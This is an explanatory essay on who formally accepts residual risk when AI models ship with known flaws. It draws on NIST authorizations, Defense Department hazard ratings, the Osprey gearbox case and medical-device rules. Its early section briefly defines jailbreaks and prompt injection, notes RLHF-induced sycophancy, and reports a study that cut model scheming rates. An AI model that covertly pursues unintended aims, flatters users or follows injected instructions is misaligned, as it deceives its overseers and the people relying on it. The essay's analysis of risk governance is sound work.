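# Who accepts the remaining risk when an AI model ships with known, unfixed failures

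## What does it mean to accept a residual risk?

Risk acceptance is a decision to proceed with a known risk without reducing it further for now. The accepted risk is usually a residual risk, one that remains after protective measures are in place. The practice is common in engineering because hardly any aircraft, power station or computer network is free of faults. Someone with the authority to accept the risk does so in writing, with stated reasons and usually under conditions.

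Companies are in a similar position when they release an AI model. Their testers find ways to make the model misbehave, their developers fix some of these failures, and the model is released with the rest. Test results alone cannot establish whether anyone at the company accepts the remaining risk in the engineers' sense, or who does.

### Why AI models ship with known weaknesses

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would, uncovers many of the known weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for weapon-making instructions presented as a scene in a novel. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page it is summarising or an email it is sorting, and the model follows them. Developers report such findings in a system card, a document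 they publish with a model to describe its testing, safeguards and known weaknesses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers have adopted this kind of documentation unevenly, and that most do not list possible misuses systematically.

Developers cannot be sure of eliminating every failure that testers find in a language model. With an ordinary software bug, a programmer can often change the faulty line and show that the fault has gone. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and the same request may produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. More training can lower that rate, but nobody can yet inspect the numbers and confirm that it has reached zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research,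 an organisation that tests models for deception. The two organisations reported cutting the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The paper treats what is left as a residual risk that the developer may accept. Even a failure rate of one in ten thousand conversations means a thousand failures in ten million.

Retraining also has side effects. One standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. It makes harmful answers rarer, but it can also make the model sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Feakins and colleagues use this side effect as their example of a risk that someone might knowingly accept. Developers therefore need to test a model again after repairing it, and they may find new problems.

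When a developer blocks one wording of a jailbreak, attackers try another. *NPR 8000.4C*, NASA's rules for managing risk, treats random component failures and deliberate attacks as different sources of risk, because the frequency of attacks is often too hard to estimate. For attacks, NASA recommends estimating a conditional likelihood, which is the chance that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it. NASA also lets its projects separate a risk from an "issue", meaning a bad outcome that has already happened or very probably will unless someone acts. A jailbreak that testers have working on the release version looks more like an issue, because the failure itself is close to certain and the uncertainty is about who will use it and for what.

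A developer that cannot train a jailbreak away can still add a filter to catch harmful answers, or close the accounts of people who keep trying. Security engineers call such a measure a compensating control, which limits the harm from an unfixed weakness. But filters sometimes fail too, so some risk always remains for someone to accept or refuse.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

Take a village hall with a steep cellar stair. The volunteers keep the folding tables down there and carry them up for events. In the vocabulary of the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military's standard for dangerous equipment, the stair is a hazard: a condition that could lead to an accident. Risk is the severity of the accident combined with its probability, so here it depends on how likely a fall is and how badly the person would be hurt. (The standard is still active, with a change dated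 September 2023 according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) listing.)

When a loss can be priced, its severity and probability can simply be multiplied. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, calculates exposure as the total loss if an event happens times the probability that it will. A 2% yearly chance of a £10,000 injury claim is therefore an exposure of £200 a year. This method fails for extreme losses. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would look infinite, and so would the exposure, however small the probability. They point instead to the British principle of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner of the risk to stop once the cost of further reduction is grossly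 out of proportion to the gain.

If the hall's manager fits a handrail and a lamp, a fall becomes less likely, and the risk that is left is the residual risk. NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* gives three definitions. Two define it as the portion of risk remaining after security measures or controls. The third is stricter, defining it as the risk that remains after responses have been both documented and performed, so an undocumented fix would not count. Organisations can also set a target for residual risk. NIST borrows a distinction from a corporate risk framework between the residual risk that management would prefer to bear and the actual residual risk, which should not exceed it.

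The American military dropped the term "residual risk" from its 2012 standard because "residual" suggests a calculation made at the end of the work. The Department of Defense requires someone to accept a risk before people are exposed to the hazard, including during trials. Its programmes therefore record an initial risk, a target risk and an "event risk" for a particular configuration of the system on a particular occasion. The older term is still useful for AI models, provided it also covers the risk to real users in a limited trial.

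### Four responses to a risk

NIST lists four things an organisation can do about a risk. It can avoid the risk, as the manager would by locking the cellar and keeping the tables elsewhere, though he would lose the use of the cellar. It can reduce the risk, as with the handrail, though this may introduce a new one. It can transfer part of the consequences to someone else, typically an insurer, who will pay for a broken leg but cannot restore the village's trust in the hall. Or it can accept the risk and do nothing more except monitor it. For an AI developer, the rough equivalents are withholding the model, adding safeguards, buying insurance, and releasing the model as it stands.

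Accepting a risk leaves the danger unchanged. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both acceptance and transfer from their account of risk mitigation because neither reduces harm. Formal acceptance does change who must answer for the outcome. In NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), that person is the risk owner, who has the authority to make the decision, is accountable for it, and bears the loss if things go wrong. The risk owner does not have to be the one who runs the system. For example, a cloud company may operate an application while the risk belongs to the business unit whose data is in it.

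Official guidance differs on which risks an organisation may accept. NIST reserves acceptance for risks within a tolerance that senior leaders have set beforehand, with measurable boundaries where possible. The Department of Defense defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation, which comes close to saying that a risk is acceptable if the right person accepts it. That sounds circular, but it is useful when nobody can put a reliable number on a risk, because the organisation must still find the right person to decide. NASA combines the two ideas. Its "risk acceptance criterion" is a rule for determining whether a given unit has the authority to accept a risk, and if the unit lacks that authority, the decision goes up to the next level of management. An AI developer needs both a limit fixed in advance and a person entitled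 to judge the case against it.

### What acceptance is not

A developer can accept a risk only if it knows about it. If it ships a model with a jailbreak nobody has found, it is exposed to that risk but has not accepted it. When accident reports or user feedback reveal a new hazard, or show that a known one is worse than people thought, the Department of Defense requires a new acceptance of the revised risk. For an AI company, the equivalent moment might come when an outside researcher sends in a working attack.

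Somebody carries the risk until a postponed fix is made, though the schedule can hide this. US federal agencies keep a plan of action and milestones for each system, which lists the open weaknesses and the tasks, resources and dates for correcting them. NIST expects the plan to include repairs that must wait because money is short or operations cannot stop. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the plan is part of a package that goes to a senior official, who must determine whether the risk of running the system is acceptable. When a team only notes in a bug tracker that it will fix a failure next quarter, no such official has made that decision.

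A waiver is permission to proceed although the system does not meet a stated requirement. Granting one does not always mean accepting a risk, because waiving a pointless requirement adds no risk. An organisation can also accept a serious risk that no requirement covers. This is easy to do with AI models because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, the field lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. When a waiver affects safety or the success of a mission, NASA sensibly requires its managers to process it as a risk acceptance, even if the project's own paperwork never uses the word "accepted". The same applies when a project cancels a test that it had committed to run. By that standard, an AI developer that cut short its promised pre-release testing would be accepting a risk, even if it called the decision something else.

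The confusion that matters most for AI is between accepting a risk and disclosing it. Volunteers who read a notice on the cellar door learn that the stair is steep, but not who decided to keep using it or why the hall did not pay for a new one. A notice is also a weak safety measure. The Department of Defense ranks signs, procedures and training as the least effective ways to deal with a hazard, below design changes, engineered devices and alarms. It advises against relying on the lowest-ranked measures alone where an accident could be catastrophic or critical.

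A system card that lists a model's weaknesses is a disclosure, and it could also be an acceptance if it identified who made the decision and why. Feakins and colleagues consider the risk owner's decision already implicit in system cards and in the act of release. That reading is generous because, although a release proves that someone decided to go ahead, an implicit decision doesn't include a name or a reason, which an outsider would most want to know.

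### The acceptance record

An acceptance record documents the decision to accept a risk. The seven fields below combine what American defence, space and computer-security bodies each ask for, and no single standard prescribes all seven. The manager of the hall could fill them in on one sheet of paper.

| Field | Entry for the cellar stair | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Steep stair; someone carrying a table could fall | The hazards and associated mishaps in the Department of Defense's tracking system |
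| Evidence | Two stumbles in last year's accident book; a builder's report | The technical basis on NASA's acceptance form; the assessment reports in NIST's authorization package |
| Remaining risk | A fall is unlikely, a broken bone possible | The residual-risk column of NIST's risk register |
| Measures in place | Handrail, lamp, two people to a table | The selected measures and proof of their effect in the Department of Defense's tracking system |
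| Named accepter | The hall's manager, by name | NIST's risk owner; the manager's decision on NASA's form |
| Reason | A new stair costs more than the hall earns in a year, and there is no space upstairs | The rationale that NASA has managers document with a decision |
| Conditions and expiry | Adult volunteers only; lapses on 30 April | NASA's periodic review; the termination date of a US federal authorization |

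The evidence for accepting a risk has to be tied to a specific version of the system. The Department of Defense keeps the configuration and supporting documents for the life of the system, so that anyone can later check what information the accepter had. AI developers often revise their models and safeguards, and an acceptance based on tests of one version does not automatically apply to the next.

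A NASA manager may delegate the work of managing a risk but stays accountable for accepting it. The agency's form also records the agreement of its technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety and health. They must agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to decide, and that the risk is acceptable. If they disagree with any of these points, the decision moves up a level.

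A bare "benefits outweigh risks" would satisfy a requirement to give reasons for accepting a risk. For safety risks, NASA also requires the justification to include a finding that people have done everything practical to eliminate or reduce the risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar expectation across safety-critical industries, where those who release a product often have to show that they could not reasonably have reduced its risks further, and the need to meet a launch date would be a weak argument for that.

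The last field keeps an acceptance from becoming permanent through neglect. NASA has each unit set an interval for reviewing the assumptions behind its acceptances, because the assumptions are usually what changes. The hall manager assumed that only adult volunteers would use the stair, but that may no longer be true once the youth club asks for the tables. Similarly, an AI developer might accept the risk of a jailbreak because its testers needed several days to make it work, but a month later somebody could post a version that takes a minute.

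## How do security teams sign off on known vulnerabilities?

Most large organisations run computer systems with known flaws, and someone has to decide whether to accept them. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (December 2018) sets out how US federal agencies make this decision. Before a system goes into use, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate, which allows it to run with its documented risks. A circular from the White House budget office requires agencies to follow the framework, as MeriTalk's *New NIST Risk Management Framework Addresses Privacy* reported when the framework was published.

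The framework has seven steps. In the first five, an agency prepares, rates how much harm a system failure could do, selects safeguards to match, installs them and tests them. The safeguards, which NIST calls "controls", range from password rules to locked server rooms. In the sixth step, Authorize, someone accepts the risk. The seventh, Monitor, lasts until the agency retires the system.

### The Authorize step

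The system owner, the manager responsible for running the system, starts by assembling an authorization package. It contains a plan describing the controls, an assessor's report on how well they work, the plan of action and milestones for correcting faults, and usually an executive summary. The owner may attach a rebuttal to the assessor's report but cannot change the findings. After a repair, the assessor adds the new result to the report and leaves the old one in place.

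The authorizing official, who will sign the decision, then determines the risk. The agency's head of information security helps, as does its head of privacy if the system holds personal data. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, this means assessing what threatens the system, where it is vulnerable, how much harm an attack would do, and how likely that harm is. The official also consults whoever oversees risk across the agency, because a weakness that seems minor in one system may matter more if other systems depend on it.

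Next the official chooses a response to each risk, usually to mitigate or accept it. If the official chooses mitigation, the planned repair goes into the plan of action, and the assessor retests the control once the repair is done. If the official accepts the risk, the finding stays in the assessment report, and the agency watches for changes in the threat or the likely harm. CMS describes acceptance as the response when a fix would cost more than the potential impact. That test is easier to pass than the British "as low as reasonably practicable" test.

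Fourth, the official signs a decision stating whether the system may operate, on what terms, until what date, and which events would reopen the question. By signing, the official accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the country. However, NIST's list of what the decision must contain does not include the official's reasons. The framework mentions a rationale for accepting certain deficiencies, but only among the things that should shape the plan of action. An agency could therefore follow the list exactly and produce a record that shows who accepted a risk but not why.

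Lastly, the official reports the decision to designated colleagues, along with any exploitable weakness that poses a significant risk. Each agency defines "significant" for itself. The package is not made public because it describes ways to attack the system. Similarly, if an AI company's system card includes no acceptance record, the company may still have one.

### Who signs, and what they can decide

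Only the authorizing official can accept the risk. A deputy can do almost all the preparation, including the analysis, but cannot sign. NIST wants a senior person because whoever signs has to understand the risk and be able to act on it. Authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or run the operations that depend on the system, so they can pay for a repair and judge what the agency would lose by switching the system off. They must also be government employees, so a contractor cannot accept a risk on an agency's behalf.

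NIST (2021) adds in an FAQ that the system owner cannot also be the authorizing official, because of the potential conflict of interest. This rule does not remove every conflict. An official in charge of benefit payments might not own the payment system but still has good reason to want it running by the first of the month. At CMS, the chief information officer signs for every system, which somewhat separates the decision from the department that wants the system but makes one person accountable for all of them.

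If the risk is acceptable, the official authorizes the system for a fixed period. The Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment & Authorization (SPA&A) Handbook*, updated in January 2025, sets a limit of three years, and CMS usually grants three. The official can attach conditions, such as a cap on users, restricted hours, extra logging, or the removal of some functions. A system that needs a live trial before all its controls are ready can get a short authorization that ends with the trial. An AI developer could similarly limit a model's first release to a few hundred vetted customers.

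If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it quickly, the official refuses to authorize the system, and a system already running has to stop. The official can also withdraw an authorization later, for example because the owner has broken its conditions or the agency no longer monitors the system properly.

### One vulnerability from scan to closure

Suppose a small agency that gives grants to local museums follows the Commerce Department's rules. On 3 March an automated scan of its application website flags an old program that converts applicants' documents to PDF. An assessor confirms and records in the assessment report that an attacker could use a specially made document to take control of the server. The program's maker offers a corrected version, but that version can't read the older file types that many small museums still send. The website's owner expects a replacement to take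 until September.

Commerce requires an entry in the plan of action for any weakness that staff cannot fix within 30 days, so the owner adds one. It describes the task, the money and staff it needs, and a schedule for choosing a product in May, testing it in July and switching over on 15 September. Meanwhile, as a compensating control, she moves the converter to an isolated server that holds no applicant records. An attacker could still spoil a day's conversions but would find it much harder to reach the museums' bank details.

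The package goes to the deputy director for grants, who is the authorizing official. He asks what would happen if the website refused the older files, and learns that about 200 museums would miss the spring deadline. He accepts the risk and writes his reason in a risk acceptance memo, which Commerce's handbook provides for in such cases. He then signs an authorization on the condition that the converter stays isolated and only registered applicants upload files. The authorization expires on 30 September, much sooner than the three-year maximum.

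In August somebody publishes working attack code for the flaw. NIST lists new threat information among the events that might prompt a review, so the official looks at the case again without waiting for September. He keeps the website open but tells staff to inspect each upload before conversion. Then the supplier runs late and the authorization is about to expire, so he has to make a new decision. He renews it to 30 November after seeing a signed contract for the new converter. He retires in October. Commerce gives an incoming official 180 days to take over responsibility for the system by signing a new decision, but the November expiry would force his successor to decide sooner.

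The new converter goes live on 20 November. Under Commerce's rules, the owner cannot close the plan entry until someone has tested the fix. The assessor therefore sends the same malicious document again, and the attack fails. The owner updates the description of the system's controls and closes the entry. The assessor will check the fix again at the next annual assessment, which must cover every weakness closed in the previous 12 months.

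### Accepted weaknesses can drop off the plan

In this example, the plan of action kept the accepted weakness open, with a repair date. NIST's framework does not guarantee this. The plan covers faults the agency intends to correct, so it doesn't need to include a deficiency that an official accepts as residual risk. That deficiency stays in the assessment report, without a deadline. Under the NIST text alone, the deputy director could have accepted the faulty converter for three years without anyone being assigned to replace it. The agency would still have to monitor the risk and revisit it at the next authorization, but neither step would set a repair date.

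A system owner can decide, based on a risk assessment, that a finding is inconsequential and leave it in the report. The authorizing official is still responsible for reading and understanding the findings, but a busy official might rely on the owner's judgment about which ones matter, even though NIST bars the owner from accepting the risk.

Commerce's 30-day rule is stricter because it applies to every deficiency, whatever its source. CMS requires staff to document the remaining risks in the system's risk assessment, and the chief information officer must then approve them through a waiver. An AI developer that wanted to keep a dated list of its accepted jailbreaks would do better to copy Commerce's rule than NIST's minimum.

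### Security exceptions and outside suppliers

Private companies usually call a waiver of their security rules an exception. For example, suppose a furniture company requires staff to install critical software updates within 14 days. An update would break one warehouse machine, so the warehouse manager asks for an exception. The security team proposes disconnecting the machine from the internet, and a more senior manager approves this arrangement until the company can replace the machine. NIST's rules do not bind the company, so it may let the same person own the machine and accept the risk unless a law or contract forbids it.

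The Commerce Department's waiver process is a published government counterpart. A bureau within the department can ask to waive a requirement that would harm its mission, business or operations. The request goes to the chief information officer's office, which consults the chief privacy officer and tracks the risk the waiver introduces. The reviewers weigh immediate needs against possible longer-term effects, and the department's interests against the effects on individuals, other organisations and the country. An AI company whose model could help people harm others should also weigh its interests against the effects on outsiders, though a company with less dangerous products might reasonably leave this out.

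The waiver also separates two decisions that companies may combine. A bureau's authorizing official accepts the risk of operating a particular system, while the department's central office decides whether the bureau may ignore a rule that applies to everyone. If the same manager made both decisions, each exception would be easier to get, and nobody would see how many had accumulated across the organisation.

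Companies take part directly in the federal procedure when they supply systems to agencies. For example, once one federal body has authorized a cloud service, another agency can reuse the existing package and sign an authorization to use. That agency's official must still read the package and consider how old the tests are and how sensitive the agency's data is. The official can ask the supplier for more controls or information. If the supplier refuses, the agency can add its own safeguards, accept a greater risk, find a more trustworthy supplier, or do without the service.

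An authorization to use includes a statement that the customer accepts the risk to its own information, a risk the first agency's signature does not cover. A business that builds a product on another company's AI model faces a similar decision, and would need comparable detail about the model's unfixed failures to make an informed choice.

### What auditors find

Recent audits cast doubt on whether agencies do all this on time. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that over 75% of federal civilian agencies missed a deadline for securing their cloud software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set the deadline, but the inspector general noted that it has no power to enforce its "binding" directives. Unlike CISA, an authorizing official can stop a system, but doing so may halt work for which the same official is responsible.

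Old problems also persist from one audit to the next. Auditors gave the Department of Veterans Affairs 19 information security recommendations in 2026, only two of them new (Jamison, 2026, *VA FISMA Audit Flags Security Gaps, Issues 19 Recommendations*). At the IRS, the US tax agency, an inspector general saw improvements in some areas but still rated the security programme "not effective" (Bracken, 2026, *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*).

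GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by the audit office that works for Congress, has the most detailed figures. It covers networked devices such as building controls and laboratory equipment. Agencies had to complete their first inventories of these by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, GAO found the following among 22 agencies:

| Requirement | Agencies meeting it |
|---|---|
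| Had established an inventory | 15 |
| Were maintaining the inventory | 11 |
| Had recorded all required details of each device | 10 |
| Had met all three requirements | 7 |

None of the 22 had reported a security waiver for such a device. But 15 agencies lacked a complete, maintained inventory, so they were poorly placed to know whether any device needed one.

This evidence is indirect because it covers cloud settings, audit recommendations and inventories, and doesn't include counts of lapsed authorizations or overdue entries in plans of action. But it shows that written requirements with deadlines often go unmet, even where auditors check and publish the results. An AI company's internal deadlines for fixing a model may get even less outside attention.

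### Paperwork and continuous authorization

People often complain that authorization turns into paperwork. The package at CMS must include at least seven documents, including a contingency plan and a record of rehearsing it. Six people or offices review the package before it reaches the chief information security officer and then the chief information officer. By then, the signatory may be relying on everyone else's approval. The documents also go out of date. A three-year authorization rests largely on tests done before it was signed, but staff may change the software every week.

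NIST knew of the problem when it revised the framework in 2018. Ron Ross, a NIST fellow, told MeriTalk that compliance should mean managing real risks, "not just satisfying a static set of controls in a checklist". The main remedy is ongoing authorization, often called continuous authorization. Once a system has had a full review and an ordinary authorization, the official can drop the expiry date if the agency monitors the system's controls well enough. The official then reviews current information at set intervals or whenever a specified event occurs. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the official must require further action or withdraw the authorization.

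At Commerce, the people responsible for a system must receive a security status report at least monthly, covering the main risks and progress on the plan of action. CMS has a dashboard that raises an alert when a measurement exceeds the agency's risk tolerance. In the museum example, a dashboard like this might have alerted the deputy director to the August attack code within days, whereas a review done only on a fixed schedule would have waited until the end of September.

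Continuous authorization suits AI developers in one respect, because they often change their models and filters. But it requires measurements that staff can repeat easily and that help the official judge the risk. NIST concedes that automated tools may not produce information on every control, and it requires people to fill the gaps by hand. It also lets each agency decide how formally the official must acknowledge that a risk remains acceptable. If an agency requires only a click on a dashboard, the official may consider the risk no more carefully than under the old system of signing an authorization every three years.

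## Who may accept which risk in weapons, medicine and industry?

A federal authorizing official accepts the risk of a whole computer system at once, including both minor and grave faults. In American weapons programmes, the Department of Defense's 2012 standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E) requires the programme to rate each hazard separately and a more senior person to accept the risk when the rating is worse. Medical-device makers and British employers follow rules that depend less on rank and more on whether anyone could reasonably reduce the risk further.

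### Rating a hazard

The rating combines severity with probability. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical accident could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day of work or do at least $100,000 of damage. Anything smaller is negligible.

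Probability runs from frequent, meaning likely to happen often in the life of a single item, down to improbable, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. The Department of Defense prefers measured failure rates but lets programmes go by the verbal descriptions where they have no figures. Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
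|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A sixth probability level, eliminated (F), applies only to hazards that are no longer present. No amount of training, warning or protective equipment can lower a hazard's probability to this level.

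The catastrophic category has no upper limit. A hazard that could kill one mechanic gets the same severity rating as one that could kill a whole town, and if the two are equally likely, the same official can accept both. This matters little for a lorry, but an AI developer worried that its model might help someone make a biological weapon would need at least one more severity category.

### The Osprey's gears before and after repair

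The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The steel in its gears sometimes contains inclusions, specks of impurity where cracks can start. In November 2023 a gear with this flaw failed on an Air Force Osprey near Japan, and all eight people on board died. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, later reviewed the Navy's unpublished December 2024 assessment of the hazard.

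The Navy had counted 20 gear failures from inclusions in about 800,000 flight hours. One caused the crash near Japan, and two more could have been catastrophic. Three events in 800,000 hours is 3.75 per million hours. A separate estimate, based on the weight of steel in the critical gears, came to 7.45 per million, which the Navy treated as an upper bound. At either rate, the hazard is catastrophic but remote, or 1D in the matrix, so the risk is Serious.

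Most of the failures had happened early in a gear's life, so the Navy put extra restrictions on aircraft with newer gearboxes. It also decided to have the steel melted three times instead of twice, which it expected to prevent 85% of the failures. That reduction would lower the upper bound to about 1.1 catastrophic failures per million flight hours. The rating after the repair is still 1D, and the Navy concluded that the risk would remain Serious for the foreseeable future.

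An 85% cut in the observed rate would leave about 0.6 failures per million hours, which rates as improbable. The risk would then drop to Medium, and the programme's own manager could accept it. Because a programme does much of its own rating, its staff can influence who has to sign. They can do this without being dishonest, since both estimates for the Osprey are defensible.

People can also misjudge a failure's severity. Seven of the 20 failures involved gears in a low-speed part of the gearbox, where five neighbouring gears carried the load and nothing else was seriously damaged. Engineers at Bell, which makes the gearbox, had assumed that a failure in a similar set of high-speed gears would be no more serious. After the crash near Japan, ground tests showed that a crack in one of the high-speed gears could destroy the gearbox in as little as five minutes.

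### Who signs at each level

MIL-STD-882E leaves the names of the accepters to other documents. The 2012 text refers readers to an instruction numbered 5000.02, but the 2023 revision refers more loosely to the "5000 series", as AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, records. The instruction that now names them is the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), on the engineering of defence systems:

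| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a military service, or the defense acquisition executive, who does so for the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The program manager, who runs the programme | No, but the representative takes part in the process |

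This instruction is still in force. *DoW Issuances*, the official list published under the department's newer name, the Department of War, includes entries from as late as August 2026 and shows no change to the 2020 text. However, the Air Force renamed its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" from 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*. The same people presumably still accept serious risks there under the new title.

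Having senior officials decide whether to accept the worst risks has practical advantages. A program manager answers for cost and schedule, and a fix may threaten both. An executive with several programs can move money between them, and a delay to one is less of a personal setback. But senior officials can still make bad decisions, as NASA's waivers for the space shuttle Challenger showed.

A military organisation can also adapt the risk matrix and the approvals if it has formal permission. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), which contains the local rules for the AEDC test complex, lets the complex's commander approve High risks without outside agreement beforehand. Two higher safety offices are told within five working days of the decision. That may suit a test site, where the commander controls the equipment and knows who is near it, but an outsider can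 no longer tell from a "High" rating how senior the approver was.

### Software without a failure rate

The matrix needs a probability, which the Department of Defense considers difficult at best to estimate for software. Past failures of one program reveal little about the next. MIL-STD-882E therefore uses the amount of control the software has instead of probability, and combines it with the severity of a possible accident. The levels of control range from software that operates dangerous equipment, with nobody able to step in before an accident, to software that has no effect on safety.

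The combination determines how much checking the software needs. If autonomous software could cause a catastrophe, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and then test its safety in depth. If they leave any of this unfinished, the programme must record a High risk. Its manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a case for someone to accept the High risk, and document that decision.

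This rule is useful for AI developers, who also find failure rates hard to measure, though for different reasons. A company could treat unfinished testing of a dangerous capability as a high risk by default. A team that wanted to skip the tests would then have to ask someone senior, who could tell it to run them.

### Acceptance before anyone is exposed

Since 7 March 2007, the Department of Defense has required that a risk be accepted before anyone is exposed to it, according to the engineering conference talk *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012). Under the previous edition of the standard, from 2000, somebody accepted the residual risk once, after the programme had implemented or exhausted every means of reducing it. By then, test crews might have been flying an aircraft for years, exposed to larger risks that nobody had formally accepted.

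The old term also encouraged programmes to "close" a hazard after acceptance and stop looking for ways to reduce it, according to Rodriguez. The 2012 revision dropped the term for both reasons. A programme now needs an acceptance for each test or release that exposes people to the hazard, although one acceptance can cover a series of tests if the equipment and surroundings stay the same.

The official must also accept a system's current risk, not the lower risk that the programme's staff hope to reach next year. The two can differ because a system may enter service before all its safety measures are in place and proven, as Gill (2012) pointed out in a companion talk, *MIL-STD-882E*. By this rule, an AI developer that released a model while its new filter was still in testing would have to accept the risk of the model without the filter.

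The rule works badly when someone discovers a hazard in equipment already in use. The crews are already exposed, so strictly the service has to obtain an acceptance instantly or stop using the whole fleet. Forbes (2015), in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, a presentation from Air Force headquarters, called this an impossible situation and described the service's answer, which it had adopted a month earlier:

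1. A program manager who finds a High risk that nobody has accepted must notify the acquisition executive and the commander representing the users within 24 hours.
2. The notice itself creates an interim acceptance, typically for several days, unless one of them objects. The program manager warns the units and looks for quick precautions.
3. Before the interim period ends, the program manager must ask for a longer acceptance, with time to find out whether a physical change could lower the risk and what it would cost.
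4. The program manager then returns with a schedule for the change, or asks for an extension. If nothing more can be done, the extension can last for the remaining life of the system.

For those first few days, the risk counts as accepted unless someone objects, which reverses the normal rule. The Air Force had a fair reason for this, because grounding a fleet is also dangerous and a careful decision takes time. AI developers have the same problem when someone reports a new jailbreak in a model used by millions of people. An interim acceptance would let them keep the model running while they investigated, provided that it expired quickly and named whoever had failed to object.

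### Why users' representatives must agree

Forbes explains that the users' representative is involved in decisions on Serious and High risks because the people who operate and maintain an aircraft will be exposed to those risks, while the officials who buy it usually will not. The representative is a command or agency whose rank matches that of the person accepting the risk, so a general deals with another general or a civilian of equal standing rather than with a captain, who would find it harder to refuse.

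The users must agree before a risk can be accepted, but Gill describes their agreement as a recommendation, which the accepting official can still turn down. The users' refusal doesn't necessarily ground an aircraft either. Under the Air Force policy, if either the acquisition executive or the users' representative will not accept a High risk, the commander of each command that flies the aircraft decides whether to ground that command's share of the fleet or accept the risk and keep flying it. The program manager and the acquisition executive can only recommend grounding a fleet.

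The representative's interests may also differ from the crew's. A commander has missions to fly and may value the aircraft more than a mechanic does, and nobody in the process represents people living under the flight path. Still, the arrangement gives someone outside the programme a right to refuse the risk, which an AI company's customers rarely have over a model's known weaknesses.

Users can meaningfully agree only to risks they know about. The Air Current reported that the Navy had known about inclusions in the Osprey's gears for more than a decade before the crash near Japan but had not told the operators. The December 2024 assessment, however, included signed acknowledgments from Marine, Air Force and Navy commanders, who had seen the failure rates when they decided to resume flying.

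The rules on rank determine who may accept a risk, but someone must also be responsible for fixing the fault, because even a well-informed decision to accept a risk does not get it repaired. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found 28 unresolved Serious and Medium risks specific to the aircraft, with a median age of about nine years. GAO recommended that the department decide who is responsible for resolving known risks, and still listed that recommendation as open in July 2026. A Navy review quoted by Defense One (2025) concluded that risks already in the programme's database had led to catastrophic outcomes in five of 12 recent major accidents.

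### Medical devices: weighing risk against benefit

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, an international standard last revised in 2019. A company's top management writes a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable, and the plan for each device sets specific criteria based on that policy. The standard contains no matrix of ranks and no fixed limit on risk.

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a deadly rhythm, but occasionally it misreads a harmless fast heartbeat and shocks a patient who is awake. The maker must first look for a safer design, such as better detection software, then for protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. The maker compares the remaining risk of needless shocks with its criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk meets them, it can move on to the next risk.

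If the risk fails the criteria and the maker cannot practicably reduce it further, the maker may gather clinical evidence on whether the medical benefit outweighs the risk. A defibrillator's benefit could well outweigh the risk of a painful shock, because a less sensitive detector would spare some patients that shock but might let others die. If the evidence doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the risk, the maker has to change the device or narrow its intended use. "Benefit" here means better health for a patient, or an improvement in patient care or public health, and does not include the maker's profits.

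Next the maker has to consider all the remaining risks together and again compare them with the benefits. This step has no real equivalent in the military matrix, where officials accept hazards one by one. The Air Current reported that the Osprey had 12 unresolved risks rated 1D. If each occurs at least once per million flight hours, together they occur at least 12 times per million. A military handbook sets the level for certifying a new aircraft at one catastrophic failure per ten million hours. The Osprey's record is better than that sum suggests, since only three of the 74 in-flight events linked to these risks had catastrophic outcomes. But the Navy acknowledged in its own review that it does not regularly go back and assess the accumulated risk.

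AI developers could make the same mistake. A model might have 20 known jailbreaks, each too slow or unreliable to worry anyone, but someone willing to try all 20 could still misuse it easily.

Once the maker has judged the overall risk acceptable, it must tell users about the significant residual risks in the documents that come with the device. The doctor and patient can then decide for themselves whether to use the defibrillator. The maker cannot make an unacceptable risk acceptable by mentioning it in a leaflet.

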